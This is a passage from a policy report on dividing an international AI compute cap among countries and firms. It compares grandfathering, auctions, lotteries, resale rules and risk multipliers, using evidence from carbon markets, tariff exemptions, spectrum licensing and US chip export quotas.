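The United States had similar disputes when it gave power companies allowances to emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, under a 1990 law. In *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, Joskow and Schmalensee found obvious rent-seeking, but simple theories about which interests would win did not explain the result well. Although Congress never voted on the allocation separately, their analysis suggests that most members would have chosen the division that lobbying produced over plausible alternatives.

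### Donations and tariff exemptions

Lobbyists can shift an allocation by a few percent under a carbon formula, but an official who decides case by case can give a firm everything it asked for or nothing. The United States created a large case-by-case system in 2018, when it put tariffs on Chinese goods and let companies ask the US Trade Representative to exempt particular products.

Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, studied about 7,000 requests for tariff exemptions from publicly traded companies, of which 1,022 (14.6 percent) succeeded. They measured political spending during the 2016 election cycle, before companies knew about the tariffs. An increase of one standard deviation in donations to Republicans raised a request's chance of success by 3.9 percentage points. The same increase in donations to Democrats, who were out of power,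 lowered it by 3.4 points. Each change equals about a quarter of the average success rate.

The penalty for donating to Democrats is the most revealing result. Lobbying can help a company by giving officials useful information, but that wouldn't explain why these donations hurt its chances. The donation results held when Fotak and colleagues accounted for differences between states and excluded the industries that gave most to Republicans. The separate effect of lobbying was less robust. Politics wasn't the only factor, since requests that met the official criteria also did better.

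The companies spent little on political influence compared with what it could bring them. For every $1 million of assets, they gave on average about $2 to Republicans and 50 cents to Democrats, and spent about $5 on lobbying. That comes to about $75,000 in total for a company with $10 billion in assets. An approved exemption added about $51 million to the median company's market value. Fotak and colleagues suggest that fear of retaliation may help explain why companies don't spend more, since a donation that helps under one government can hurt under the next.

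The evidence on tariff exemptions covers one administration, as a summary for the Cato Institute acknowledges. The incentives to use political influence would probably be stronger with compute permits. A tariff exemption applied to every company that imported the product, so it often helped a favoured company's competitors too. A compute permit would help only the firm that received it and leave less compute for its rivals.

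### Where officials can help a firm

| Method | What a firm would lobby for | How officials could favour one firm |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | A baseline year when its share was high, or a successful appeal | Choose a general rule that happens to suit it |
| Benchmarking | A generous benchmark, or a place on the list of protected industries | Define the product or industry narrowly |
| Administrative assignment | Criteria and weights that match its plans, and high scores | Choose it |
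| Auction | Rules on who may bid, the size of each lot, the date and the minimum price | Exclude its rivals, or write a discount that only it can claim |

Britain's first carbon plan had two openings for political influence before anyone appealed. As Melnick describes, officials first divided the national total among industries by projecting their emissions. They then divided each industry's share among its plants, mostly by average emissions from 1998 to 2003. Industries would lobby over the projections, and plants would lobby over which years were used for the average.

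A grandfathering formula offers less protection against political favouritism in a small industry. With only four AI firms, lawmakers could easily choose a baseline that favours one of them without naming it in the law. This is harder with thousands of plants, because a baseline that helps one owner is likely to help many others.

Free allocation also gives its recipients a reason to oppose ending it. Carbon Market Watch's *Climate hypocrisy* (2025) reports that European industry first supported the EU's charge on imports, then turned against it as the loss of free allowances came closer. The group campaigns against free allowances and requested the analysis behind this claim, but the companies would have had a financial reason to change their position.

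Under administrative assignment, officials can favour a firm after they know who has applied. India's telecoms minister moved a cut-off date once the applications were in, and American commissioners overruled their own examiner to give an airline a television channel.

An auction makes it difficult for officials to help a politically connected applicant that can't use a permit profitably at the market price. That applicant will buy nothing, even if every official wants it to win. To help it, officials would have to offer a large discount or reserve a share of permits, and competitors would see that rule before the auction. Competitors may still not see who is behind a bidder, as DISH's use of small-business discounts showed.

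It is much easier to use auction rules to keep a firm out. Suppose the authority requires a security certificate that takes two years to obtain, and only the entrant lacks one. The price falls from $60 million to $50 million, and the incumbent buys 70 permits and the conglomerate 50. Their annual profits rise by $645 million and $445 million, so together they could gain nearly $1.1 billion a year from a rule that sounds like a sensible precaution. The state loses $1.2 billion in revenue, and the compute earns $300 million less.

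Lot sizes can have the same effect. If the authority sells permits only in blocks of 20, an entrant with $550 million can't afford a single block at $60 million a permit. An early auction date would also favour firms that already have cash over an entrant still raising money.

Auctions also redirect some lobbying from compute allocations to public spending. Under free allocation, mainly the firms covered by the cap compete for the scarcity rent. If the state collects $7.2 billion at auction, every group that wants public money has a reason to lobby for a share.

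Firms that have to buy permits may also lobby for a higher cap. *Lobbying for carbon permits in Europe* (2014) found that countries that auctioned some of their early carbon allowances issued relatively more allowances, particularly to politically powerful industries. Governments may have been compensating those industries for having to pay. A compute authority that auctions every permit couldn't compensate firms with free permits, but it could still raise the cap.

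### Formulas, oversight and disclosure

Published formulas probably reduce favours to individual firms without ending favours to whole industries. In Britain, officials started with a technical projection, and the connected firms gained through the appeals that followed. EU-wide benchmarks removed national governments' discretion in 2013, but Burghaus and colleagues found almost the same link with lobbying in manufacturing when they included that year. In most countries, by contrast, power companies no longer had free allowances to lobby for.

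The best evidence that outside oversight limits political influence comes from a second set of American tariffs, on steel and aluminium. Companies could also request exemptions from these, but the Commerce Department handled the requests, the public could comment, and an inspector general oversaw the process. Fotak and colleagues examined 14,671 requests and found no link between political spending and success, and the official criteria seemed to explain the decisions.

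The comparison is encouraging but not conclusive. The Commerce Department approved almost 89 percent of the steel and aluminium exemption requests, so most companies had little need for political favours. Compute permits would be scarce, more like the exemptions for Chinese goods. The steel and aluminium process also had both an inspector general and public comments, so it is unclear which one mattered. Formal independence may not be enough without such checks, since the American commissioners who favoured the airline belonged to an independent agency.

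Disclosing donations seems to do little to prevent favouritism. The donations that Fotak and colleagues studied were on public record, yet share prices rose by about 2 percent when a company with unfavourable political ties won an exemption and not when a well-connected one did, apparently because investors already expected the favouritism. British MPs had also declared the ties that Rode studied. Disclosure is more useful when a losing firm can use it to challenge the decision.

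None of these studies compares all three methods for the same asset, so any ranking rests partly on reasoning about how the methods work. An auction with a single clearing price gives officials the least room to favour a particular firm at the award, because they only add up bids. The risk comes earlier, when they decide who may bid and for how much. Grandfathering also leaves officials little choice at the award if they can't grant individual appeals, but with so few AI firms, they could pick a baseline that favours one of them. Administrative assignment gives officials the most room, and they have it at the last stage, when they know exactly whom they would be helping. The claim that markets don't favour the connected is therefore roughly right only about the sale itself. A compute authority that chose auctions would need its strongest safeguards in the rules set before the sale, for instance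 by fixing eligibility before any firm registers and letting an excluded lab appeal before the bidding starts.

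## Dividing a cap among countries before dividing it among firms

Governments would probably divide an international compute cap twice, first among countries and then among the firms in each country. Plan A's national caps would need both steps, while the limits on training runs that Scher and colleagues propose mostly avoid having to divide a cap.

A poor division of permits among countries can lead to a poor division among firms, even if each country runs its own auction well. In the running example, suppose the incumbent lab and the entrant are in country A, and the conglomerate and the politically connected applicant are in country B. A treaty gives each country 60 of the 120 permits, and each government auctions its share to its own firms. In country A, permits sell for $70 million each, and the incumbent buys 50 and the entrant 10. In country B, they sell for $40 million each, and the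 conglomerate buys all 60. The compute earns $300 million less than it would after a single auction across both countries, and the entrant gets half as many permits.

If firms could trade across the border, the conglomerate would sell 20 permits to the firms in country A for $1.2 billion, and the treaty's division of the cap between countries would affect only who got the money. But governments that fear each other's AI might well ban such sales.

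A small national share can also determine how compute is divided among firms. If a country is allowed 50,000 chips and a useful training run needs all of them, only one lab can get enough, whether the government uses an auction or a contest.

### Between 4 and 72 percent for the United States

World AI compute has reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. That is about twelve times the total implied by the incomplete October 2025 count in the *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development*. The table divides a cap of 17.1 million under five possible rules. Population and GDP shares are rounded from UN and IMF estimates.

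| Rule for national shares | US share (%) | China's share (%) | US quota (million H100-equivalents) | China's quota (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips have gone since 2022 | 72 | 10 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| Who owned the chips at the end of 2025 | 70 | 5 | 12.0 | 0.9 |
| GDP at market exchange rates | 26 | 17 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| GDP adjusted for local prices | 15 | 20 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
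| Population | 4 | 17 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

Under the population rule, the United States would have to idle about 94 percent of its chips, while China could expand its stock by 70 percent. If the cap were divided according to current holdings, the United States would keep about seven times as much compute as China.

"Current holdings" is a vague term. The figures for where chips have gone come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and includes chips that China makes itself. The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts only the five largest owners on the US side. It leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third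 of China's total. China could get a quota for those chips only if it admitted having them and the United States agreed to reward the smuggling.

The baseline date also affects each country's share. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the past twelve months account for about 60 percent of all the AI computing power ever sold. A country that started building late would lose most of its claim if negotiators chose a baseline even a year old.

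Peter McCluskey, a blogger who largely endorses Plan A, thinks the national caps would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. He sees no obvious answer that each side would expect the other to settle on (a Schelling point). He thinks a per-person limit would reduce China's lead, and that the United States would object to caps based on what each country had when it signed. He also expects disputes about what counts as a robot, and suggests leaving the robot cap out of the main deal for a year or two so that it doesn't delay the rest.

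McCluskey's examples seem to be about robots, of which China has more. With AI chips the interests are reversed, because dividing them by current holdings would favour the United States and dividing them by population would favour China. The two countries could agree to divide both robots and chips by current holdings, so that each keeps its lead in one of them. It is unclear whether either would accept the other's lead, since each presumably wants a deal partly because it fears what the other could do with that lead.

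Dividing the cap by GDP at market exchange rates might be the nearest thing to a compromise. If the United States and China were the only countries sharing the cap, this would give the United States about 60 percent, compared with 88 percent if shares were based on where chips have gone and 20 percent if they were based on population. But the United States would still have to idle nearly two-thirds of its chips, and it can keep using all of them by refusing to sign. China can refuse too, and a cap that bound only the United States would help China catch up, so each country can block the rule that the other likes best.

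Bargaining would more likely produce a mixture, such as

share = w × (share of holdings) + (1 − w) × (share of population),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. With w at 0.5, the United States gets 38 percent and China 13.5 percent. The formula looks principled, but the negotiators would simply haggle over w. Raising it by one percentage point gives the United States another 116,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $3.6 billion at $31,000 a chip.

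Applying the same growth limit to every country is also a choice about shares, because it grandfathers the existing ones. If Plan A's fourfold annual growth applied to each country separately, the American total would remain seven times China's, and the gap between them would grow from 10.6 million H100-equivalents to more than 42 million in a year. Countries' shares would also depend heavily on where the treaty counted production. Because TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, a quota based on factory location would leave most countries other than Taiwan with nearly nothing.

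### Carbon plans written by each government

For each of the first two periods of the EU's carbon market, 2005 to 2007 and 2008 to 2012, every government wrote a national allocation plan that set the number of allowances it would issue and divided them among its plants. The European Commission could reject a plan, but it did not set the overall cap, which was the sum of the approved plans.

Each government had a reason to issue more allowances to its own firms. Suppose ten countries issue 100 allowances each, the price is €20, and every 10 extra allowances lower it by 80 cents. If one country issues 110, the price drops to €19.20 and its firms' allowances are worth €2,112 instead of €2,000. In each of the other nine countries, the total value of allowances falls by €80. If all ten countries issue 110, the price drops to €12 and each country's allowances are worth €1,320. Even then, a country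 that went back to 100 would be slightly worse off, because its allowances would be worth €1,280.

Governments also had no verified emissions data against which to check the figures from companies, which wanted more allowances.

The first verified emissions figures came out in spring 2006. Leaks suggested that France, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and others had emitted much less than their allowances covered, according to NS Energy. The allowance price fell from €30 on 24 April to €11.50 on 2 May, according to IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006), and had recovered only to about €14 by mid-May.

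The surplus behind this collapse was fairly small. Buchner and Ellerman (2006), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, found that emissions in 2005 were about 4 percent lower than the allowances plants had received. With another year of data, Ellerman and Buchner (2008), in *Over-allocation or abatement?*, put the gap at about 3 percent for 2005 and 2006 together. Some of it may reflect real cuts, since companies faced a significant carbon price for much of that time. Companies couldn't carry spare allowances over into 2008, so the price fell once traders realised there would be more than enough until the end of 2007. By late 2007 it was a few cents.

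Some governments had been stricter. British plants emitted more than their allowances covered and had to buy extra allowances from abroad, so Britain's tighter plan sent money to companies in countries with looser plans. A country that accepted a modest share of a compute cap would run the same risk if its rivals could set their own shares.

Governments again proposed generous allocations for 2008 to 2012, although the allowance price had just collapsed. Neuhoff, Ferrario and colleagues (2006) compared the proposed plans with projected emissions and found that together the plans exceeded the historical trend. They estimated a 15 percent chance that emissions would stay below the cap even if allowances cost nothing. Companies could also use credits from projects abroad. With 100 million tonnes of credits a year, supply would exceed demand in half of the cases without a carbon price and in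 80 percent of the cases with a price of €20, so the market could hardly have sustained that price.

The Commission cut the plans by about 10 percent overall, taking more than a quarter from Poland's and nearly half from Estonia's. Both countries sued, and in 2009 a European court ruled that the Commission had exceeded its powers. By then the EU had decided to abolish national plans. Since 2013 it has set one cap for the whole market and used the same free-allocation rules in every country. This removed the incentive for each government to inflate its own total, but a single cap can still be too loose. By 2013 the recession and foreign credits had left nearly 2 billion spare allowances.

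EU governments now divide among themselves the allowances they auction and the revenue from them. For 2013 to 2020, they shared out 88 percent of these allowances according to past emissions, gave 10 percent to lower-income countries, and gave 2 percent to countries that had cut emissions early. Governments could argue about those percentages without changing the cap or the number of free allowances a cement works received. Compute negotiators could copy this by holding one auction for firms from every country and bargaining only over how to divide the revenue. The United States and China would then each have to accept that the other's labs might outbid their own.

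### Fifty thousand chips per country

In January 2025 the United States adopted the closest thing to national compute quotas that any country has put into law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued a rule on the "diffusion" of AI chips that sorted countries into three groups. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 18 allies in the top group with the United States, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, and more than twenty countries in the bottom group, including China and Russia. Exporters could expect approval for the top group and refusal for the bottom one, while all other countries had quotas.

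The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), on which an H100 scores about 15,800. Each country in the middle group could import 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). That is about 0.3 percent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents now in the world. The quota was the same for every country, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out, so India could import one H100 for every 29,000 people and Iceland one for every eight.

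Officials would normally approve licences until a country's quota was full and refuse them after that, which created a queue within each country. A company that applied in early 2025 would probably get its chips, while one that applied in 2027 with a better use for them might find none left. Governments could double their quotas by signing an agreement with the United States.

Many imports didn't count towards the quota. Rhodium Group notes that weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 were exempt. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* reports that a company could also order up to 1,700 H100-equivalents without a licence. At that limit, 30 companies could together import more than the national quota, so a large buyer would have had a reason to order through several small firms.

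The most valuable exemption was for companies that BIS approved as "validated end users". These companies no longer needed a licence for each shipment, and their chips did not count against the host country's quota (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025).

Companies from the United States and its allies could apply for a universal version of this status. When the rule came out, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that American companies had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter outside the top group of countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country.

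These percentages suited the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Seven percent of that is 350,000, seven times the quota for a whole country. A cloud company with 100,000 could have placed only 7,000 in the same country. The limits did restrict where big companies could build. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that they tend to build wherever power is cheap and governments offer good incentives.

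A company from a middle-group country could apply only for a national version of the status. Its government first had to reach an agreement with the United States, according to The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). A company its government was keen to promote would probably have found this easier than an unknown start-up. Local companies without the status had to share the national quota, except for small exempt orders. The rule's rationale, as quoted in The Diplomat, was that the quotas would let these countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier".

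On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports. As a result, nobody found out how fast the quotas would fill, and the effects on different companies are inferred from the rule's arithmetic rather than observed.

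After the quotas were removed, officials still had to decide how to divide exports among countries. In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that negotiating separate deals with dozens of countries would overwhelm officials with thousands of licensing decisions. It expected either lopsided deals or a backlog that unintentionally blocked exports.

### Limits on chip exports in 2026

American rules still tie some chip exports to a quantity. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, which it had previously presumed it would refuse. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits the total computing power of each model exported to China and Macau to half of what American customers have received since that model went on sale.

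CNAS (2026), an American think tank, estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85 percent of them to American customers. On that estimate, China could buy up to 850,000. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so these chips would increase the 1.7 million H100-equivalents in the table by about half.

This limit is a ratio rather than a cap: for every two more H200s Nvidia sells to American customers, it may sell one more to China. Because the rule counts all sales since launch, an older model that has already sold well in America also gets a large Chinese quota immediately.

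The rule has no formula for dividing the chips among Chinese companies. Exporters choose which orders to submit, and officials judge each application. Exporters must also show that sales to China won't delay any American order.

*Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports that BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026. The replacement has no national quotas, but it sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, for restricting remote access to chips by companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes.

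The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that companies with pending sales have 90 days to get a licence. Gayed, who writes for investors, adds that companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt and have had to file monthly reports since 1 December. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore have to wait for a licence before installing chips that an American competitor in the same city can install without one.

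## Permit length, resale, lotteries and mixed systems

An authority that allocates compute permits must also decide how long a permit lasts, whether the holder may leave it unused and who may buy it from the holder. These terms can matter as much as how the permits are first allocated. For example, if a government auctions permits that renew automatically, it is grandfathering them from the second term onwards.

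### Why compute needs its own terms

Thousands of European sites need carbon allowances. By contrast, only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A lab that misses one permit sale could lose its only big run of the year.

A radio frequency works as well after twenty years as on the first day, but AI chips become obsolete within a few years. Software progress also lets a lab do more with the same permit over time. If better algorithms triple what developers can do with the same chips each year, a lab with an unchanged number of permits could do nine times as much after two years. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state's governor, warns that such progress may force governments to update compute thresholds very often.

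A tonne of carbon dioxide also does the same damage whoever emits it, while the danger from compute depends on the user. The California experts note that training compute predicts risk poorly, partly because it leaves out how a developer distributes the finished model. The terms of a compute permit therefore probably need to take into account who the buyer is, which the terms of a carbon allowance can ignore.

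### One year or ten

Suppose that after three years the incumbent lab and the entrant in the running example have swapped places, so that the entrant's first permit is worth $119 million and the incumbent's $79 million. In a yearly auction, the entrant would then buy 60 permits and the incumbent 20. If both had bought ten-year permits at the start and couldn't trade, the incumbent would still have 60 and the entrant 20, and the compute would earn $1.6 billion a year less. With resale, the entrant could buy 40 permits from the incumbent for about $2.4 billion a year. That would put the compute to its best use, but the entrant would have to pay its main rival, which might refuse to sell.

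Renewal can make this advantage permanent. When Congress allowed spectrum auctions in 1993, it let the FCC auction new licences but not the renewal of existing ones, as Hazlett (1998) explains in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*. A company that had won a licence once could keep it without facing another bidder. The state doesn't necessarily lose money, because bidders who expect to renew will pay more at the start, but the higher initial price favours rich firms. If firms had to pay for a ten-year permit in advance, it would cost at least $500 million in the running example, ignoring interest. An entrant with $550 million, enough for ten one-year permits, could buy only one ten-year permit.

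Short permits have a drawback too. A data centre takes years to build and pay off, and investors will hesitate to fund one if its owner could lose every permit within twelve months. The authority could sell three-year permits and stagger them so that a third expire each year. Forty of the 120 would then come up for sale each year, so firms could plan ahead and a newcomer would never wait more than a year for a sale.

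Long permits also do more harm to competition when the cap grows slowly or not at all. Under Plan A, the cap grows fourfold each year, so the first year's permits would cover only a sixteenth of the total two years later, whereas under a fixed cap they would still cover all of it.

Long permits also make a cap harder to tighten. If software progress made 120 permits' worth of compute too dangerous, a government that had sold the permits for ten years would have to buy some back or fight the owners in court. It could avoid this by defining each permit as a share of the cap, so that cutting the cap by a quarter would cut every permit by a quarter. Firms would bid less for permits that could shrink, but keeping control of the total seems worth the lost revenue.

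Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save unused allowances for later. This is reasonable for their goal of saving energy, but risky under a safety cap. An incumbent that used only 30 of its 60 annual permits for two years could use 120 units of compute in the third, which equals the whole industry's annual cap. Better algorithms would also let it do more with each saved permit. Unused permits under a safety cap should therefore expire.

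### Near-empty flights and pointless computing

An authority might go further and take away permits that firms don't use, since an incumbent may be hoarding them to keep out rivals. European airports have a similar rule for take-off and landing slots. An airline must use at least 80 percent of its slots in a season to keep them for the same season a year later, as Soone (2022) explains in *'Ghost flights'*. Otherwise the slots go back into a pool for other airlines. An airline can keep its slots indefinitely as long as it meets the target, which the industry calls grandfather rights.

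The rule gives airlines a reason to fly nearly empty planes when demand falls. The EU suspended it in March 2020 and later brought it back with a target of 50 percent. DW's *EU airlines seek relief to avoid 'ghost flights'* (2022) reports that the Lufthansa group cut 33,000 flights in the winter of 2021–22 but said it would have to operate 18,000 others to keep its slots, despite weak demand. Lufthansa denied that these flights were empty, and a European Commission spokesperson had seen no evidence of airlines flying empty planes. The evidence of waste comes mainly from a company that wanted the rule relaxed. The head of Wizz Air, a low-cost rival, opposed relaxing it because Wizz Air was ready to use the slots itself.

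Britain relaxed its version of the rule in 2026, after conflict in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz. Airlines could hand back up to 10 percent of their slots without losing their rights to them, and Gatwick Airport's legal challenge failed, according to Clyde & Co's *No Landing for Gatwick's Challenge* (2026). A UK Parliament document gives the risk of near-empty flights as one reason for the change.

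Airlines made little use of the offer. *Utilisation of the UK Governments alleviation related to fuel Situation (NS26)* (2026), from the UK's slot coordinator, ACL, shows that they returned 0.54 percent of their summer slots in a first round and 0.24 percent in a second, when they could have returned 5 percent each time. The danger of ghost flights may have been small, or the usual rule, which lets airlines leave a fifth of their slots unused, may already have given them enough flexibility.

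An AI lab could meet such a target by running pointless jobs, as it could with production thresholds for free permits. Suppose it has permits for 100,000 chips and must use 80 percent of the available hours, but has useful work for only 50 percent. At the earlier figures of $0.10 for electricity and $3 for a permit per chip-hour, running pointless jobs for the other 30 percent would cost about $26 million a year and let the lab keep permits worth $2.6 billion. An inspector can see that a cabin is empty, but would struggle to prove that a training experiment was never meant to work.

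Paying firms to give up idle permits would work better than punishing firms that hold them. The authority could auction unused chip-hours and pass the money to the permit holder. A lab that ran pointless jobs instead would lose $3 an hour in sales, on top of the ten cents it spends on electricity. It might still do so to hurt a rival, but hoarding would be about thirty times as expensive.

### Who may buy a permit

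Resale is valuable because officials make mistakes and firms' needs change. In the running example, it recovered the $700 million that the officials' poor split would have wasted. Mulkern (2026) notes in *Investors are buying pollution permits on secondary market* that American states auction carbon permits every quarter, while companies can trade them daily. A lab whose plans change between auctions would need a similar market for compute permits.

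Khezr (2024), in *Carbon Pricing and Resale in Emission Trading Systems*, argues that resale may encourage speculation and leave permits with the wrong firms, and that governments could instead hold frequent auctions to respond to changing demand. Frequent auctions are more attractive for carbon than for compute, because they would make it easier for a few labs to collude.

Resale also gives an incumbent a cheaper way to remove a competitor. Shutting the entrant out of the auction made sense only if its absence was worth about $2.7 billion a year to the incumbent. After the auction, the incumbent could buy the entrant's 20 permits. They earn the entrant $1,390 million and would earn the incumbent $990 million, so both firms could gain from the deal if the entrant's absence were worth more than $400 million a year to the incumbent. To prevent this, a holding limit has to cover later purchases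 and mergers as well as the auction.

The buyer may also be less careful than the seller. Suppose a permit is worth $10 million more to a lab with weak security than to its current holder, but the sale would add $25 million to the expected harm to the public. The two firms would gain $10 million between them, but society as a whole would be $15 million worse off. A list of approved buyers could prevent such sales without the delay of reviewing every trade. Officials would need clear criteria for the list, because a firm left off it could not buy permits from any other holder.

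### The cellular lotteries

Some governments have awarded licences by lottery. After slow hearings for the largest mobile-phone markets, the FCC awarded the other 1,408 licences this way between 1984 and 1989, because Congress had refused to let it hold auctions.

Applicants were supposed to prove that they had the money and skill to build a network. Application mills produced the paperwork for them, and the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, or more than 280 for each licence. Hazlett estimates that applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion, roughly $1,250 to $2,500 per application. Many winners were speculators who sold their licences to real phone companies. Paul Milgrom, quoted by Penn State, also blames the lotteries of small licences for breaking up the industry geographically and delaying a nationwide service. A compute lottery could do similar damage by scattering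 permits among firms that each have too few for a useful training run.

### When a lottery beats an auction

There is nevertheless a good argument for lotteries when some buyers are short of cash. Che, Gale and Kim (2013) proved in *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents* that, in this case, assigning a good at random below its market price and allowing resale can put it to better use than a competitive market does. Some of the good goes to people who value it but couldn't have paid the market price, and they keep it, while winners with little use for it sell.

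Suppose 40 labs each want one permit and the authority has 20. Half the labs have a good use, worth $100 million, and half have a weak use, worth $40 million. In each group, half the labs are rich and half have only $20 million in cash. In an auction the price is $40 million, so the 20 rich labs get all the permits, and ten of those labs have weak uses.

If the authority charges $10 million and draws the winners at random, five labs of each type win on average. The ten winners with good uses keep their permits. Of the ten with weak uses, five sell to the rich labs that have good uses but lost the draw. This result is better than the auction's, although the five losing labs with good uses and little cash still can't buy permits.

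| Method | Permits in good uses | Permits in weak uses | Total value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 10 | 10 | 1,400 |
| Lottery without resale | 10 | 10 | 1,400 |
| Lottery with resale | 15 | 5 | 1,700 |
| The same lottery with 160 speculators | 11 | 9 | 1,460 |
| Permits for the 20 cash-poor labs, with resale | 20 | 0 | 2,000 |

A lottery without resale ties with the auction here only because the example has two values. It does worse than the auction in the general model that Che and colleagues analyse.

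Speculators can destroy most of the lottery's benefit. If 160 outsiders with no use for compute enter, they win 16 of the 20 permits on average and sell them to rich labs for $40 million each. Only one lab with a good use for compute but little cash wins a permit. Che and colleagues proved that as the number of speculators grows, even the best possible scheme with unrestricted resale does no better than a market. They cite the cellular lotteries as an example of how many people a cheap lottery can attract.

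An earlier version, Che, Gale and Kim (2012), suggests banning resale temporarily. Suppose the authority charges $20 million for a one-year permit and forbids resale for six months. When the ban ends, the remaining half-year is worth only $20 million to a lab with a weak use. A speculator who sells at that price makes no profit, and so has no reason to enter. The permits earn at least $1,550 million over the year, which is less than with immediate resale and no speculators but still more than in an auction.

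The authority can do better still if it knows which labs are short of cash. In the example, giving the permits to those 20 labs produces the best possible result, because the ten with weak uses sell to the ten rich labs with good uses. Kim and Lee's *Assigning Property Rights to Scarce Resources when Individual Wealth Levels are Observable* similarly finds that giving priority to the poorest applicants and allowing resale is more efficient than a lottery. But wealth can be hard to observe. DISH claimed small-business discounts through two companies that had almost no revenue of their own.

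These models assume that each buyer wants one permit. If the authority instead held a separate draw among the four firms in the running example for each of the 120 permits, each firm would get about 30. The entrant would have enough even with no cash, but the politically connected applicant could sell its 30 for $1.8 billion. Large labs would also have a strong reason to enter several times through affiliates. A lottery is therefore more suitable for a small share of permits than for the whole cap, provided many genuine small labs are competing for that share.

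### Making risky users pay more

The amount of compute a permit covers could also depend on how risky its user is. Christoph's World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes capping the compute used for high-stakes training runs and issuing tradable permits. Independent evaluations would inform a risk multiplier for each developer. A run of 40 units would need 30 permits at a multiplier of 0.75 and 60 at a multiplier of 1.5. At $60 million a permit, the safer developer would pay $1.8 billion and the riskier one $3.6 billion. The riskier developer could therefore justify spending up to $1.8 billion on safeguards that earned it the lower multiplier.

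The multipliers also change who gets the compute. In the table, the authority auctions 120 permits, and each firm must hand in a number of permits equal to its multiplier for every unit of compute it uses.

| Official judgement | Permit price ($ million) | Incumbent's compute | Conglomerate's compute | Entrant's compute | Incumbent's profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm has a multiplier of 1 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 1,770 |
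| Incumbent has 2, others have 1 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 190 |
| Incumbent has 1, others have 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 3,160 |

The second row is a great improvement if the incumbent is twice as dangerous as its rivals, but if officials wrongly judge the rivals more dangerous, they shut out the entrant. The difference is worth almost $3 billion a year to the incumbent, so it would lobby hard over its own score and its rivals'. Auctioning the permits wouldn't remove this reason to lobby, because the multiplier would still determine how much compute a permit covers for each firm.

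Whoever controls the multipliers therefore has much of the power that officials have under administrative assignment. In Christoph's scheme, a regulator decides which runs count as high-stakes and sets the cap, but the article does not settle who converts an evaluation into a multiplier. Using a fixed public formula, and preventing labs and the regulator from choosing evaluators case by case, would limit favouritism. But a public formula would also help labs learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. Large labs can spread the cost of preparing for evaluations over more compute, which might give them lower multipliers than equally careful start-ups.

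Low multipliers could also loosen the cap. If every lab earned a multiplier of 0.5, the 120 permits would cover 240 units of compute. The authority could keep total compute fixed by adjusting the number of permits, but then a lab's costs would depend on its rivals' scores as well as its own safeguards.

Christoph acknowledges several of the difficulties, including labs that split a large run into small ones to stay below the threshold, but still considers imperfect pricing better than none. Christoph compares the scheme with rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans. The case for imperfect pricing is more convincing for large, obvious differences in safety than for small ones, so a few broad risk classes might work better than a precise score.

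### Splitting the 120 permits

An authority can use different methods for different parts of the cap. Suppose it issues one-year permits, auctions 90 of them openly, and reserves 20 for new and small firms, which bid against each other. It assigns the last ten for free to public purposes, such as university research. The entrant again has only $550 million.

| Part | Permits | Recipients | Price per permit ($ million) |
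|---|---|---|---|
| Open auction | 90 | Incumbent 55, conglomerate 35 | 65 |
| Reserve | 20 | Entrant 15, connected applicant 5 | 35 |
| Public purposes | 10 | Universities and public laboratories | 0 |

The four firms earn $9,195 million from their compute, $670 million less than if the authority auctioned everything. The mixed system is therefore worth its cost if each of the ten public permits brings more than $67 million in benefits, or somewhat less if customers gain from an entrant having 15 permits instead of ten. The state collects $6,550 million, almost the same as the $6,600 million from a full auction, because permits sell at a higher price in the smaller open auction.

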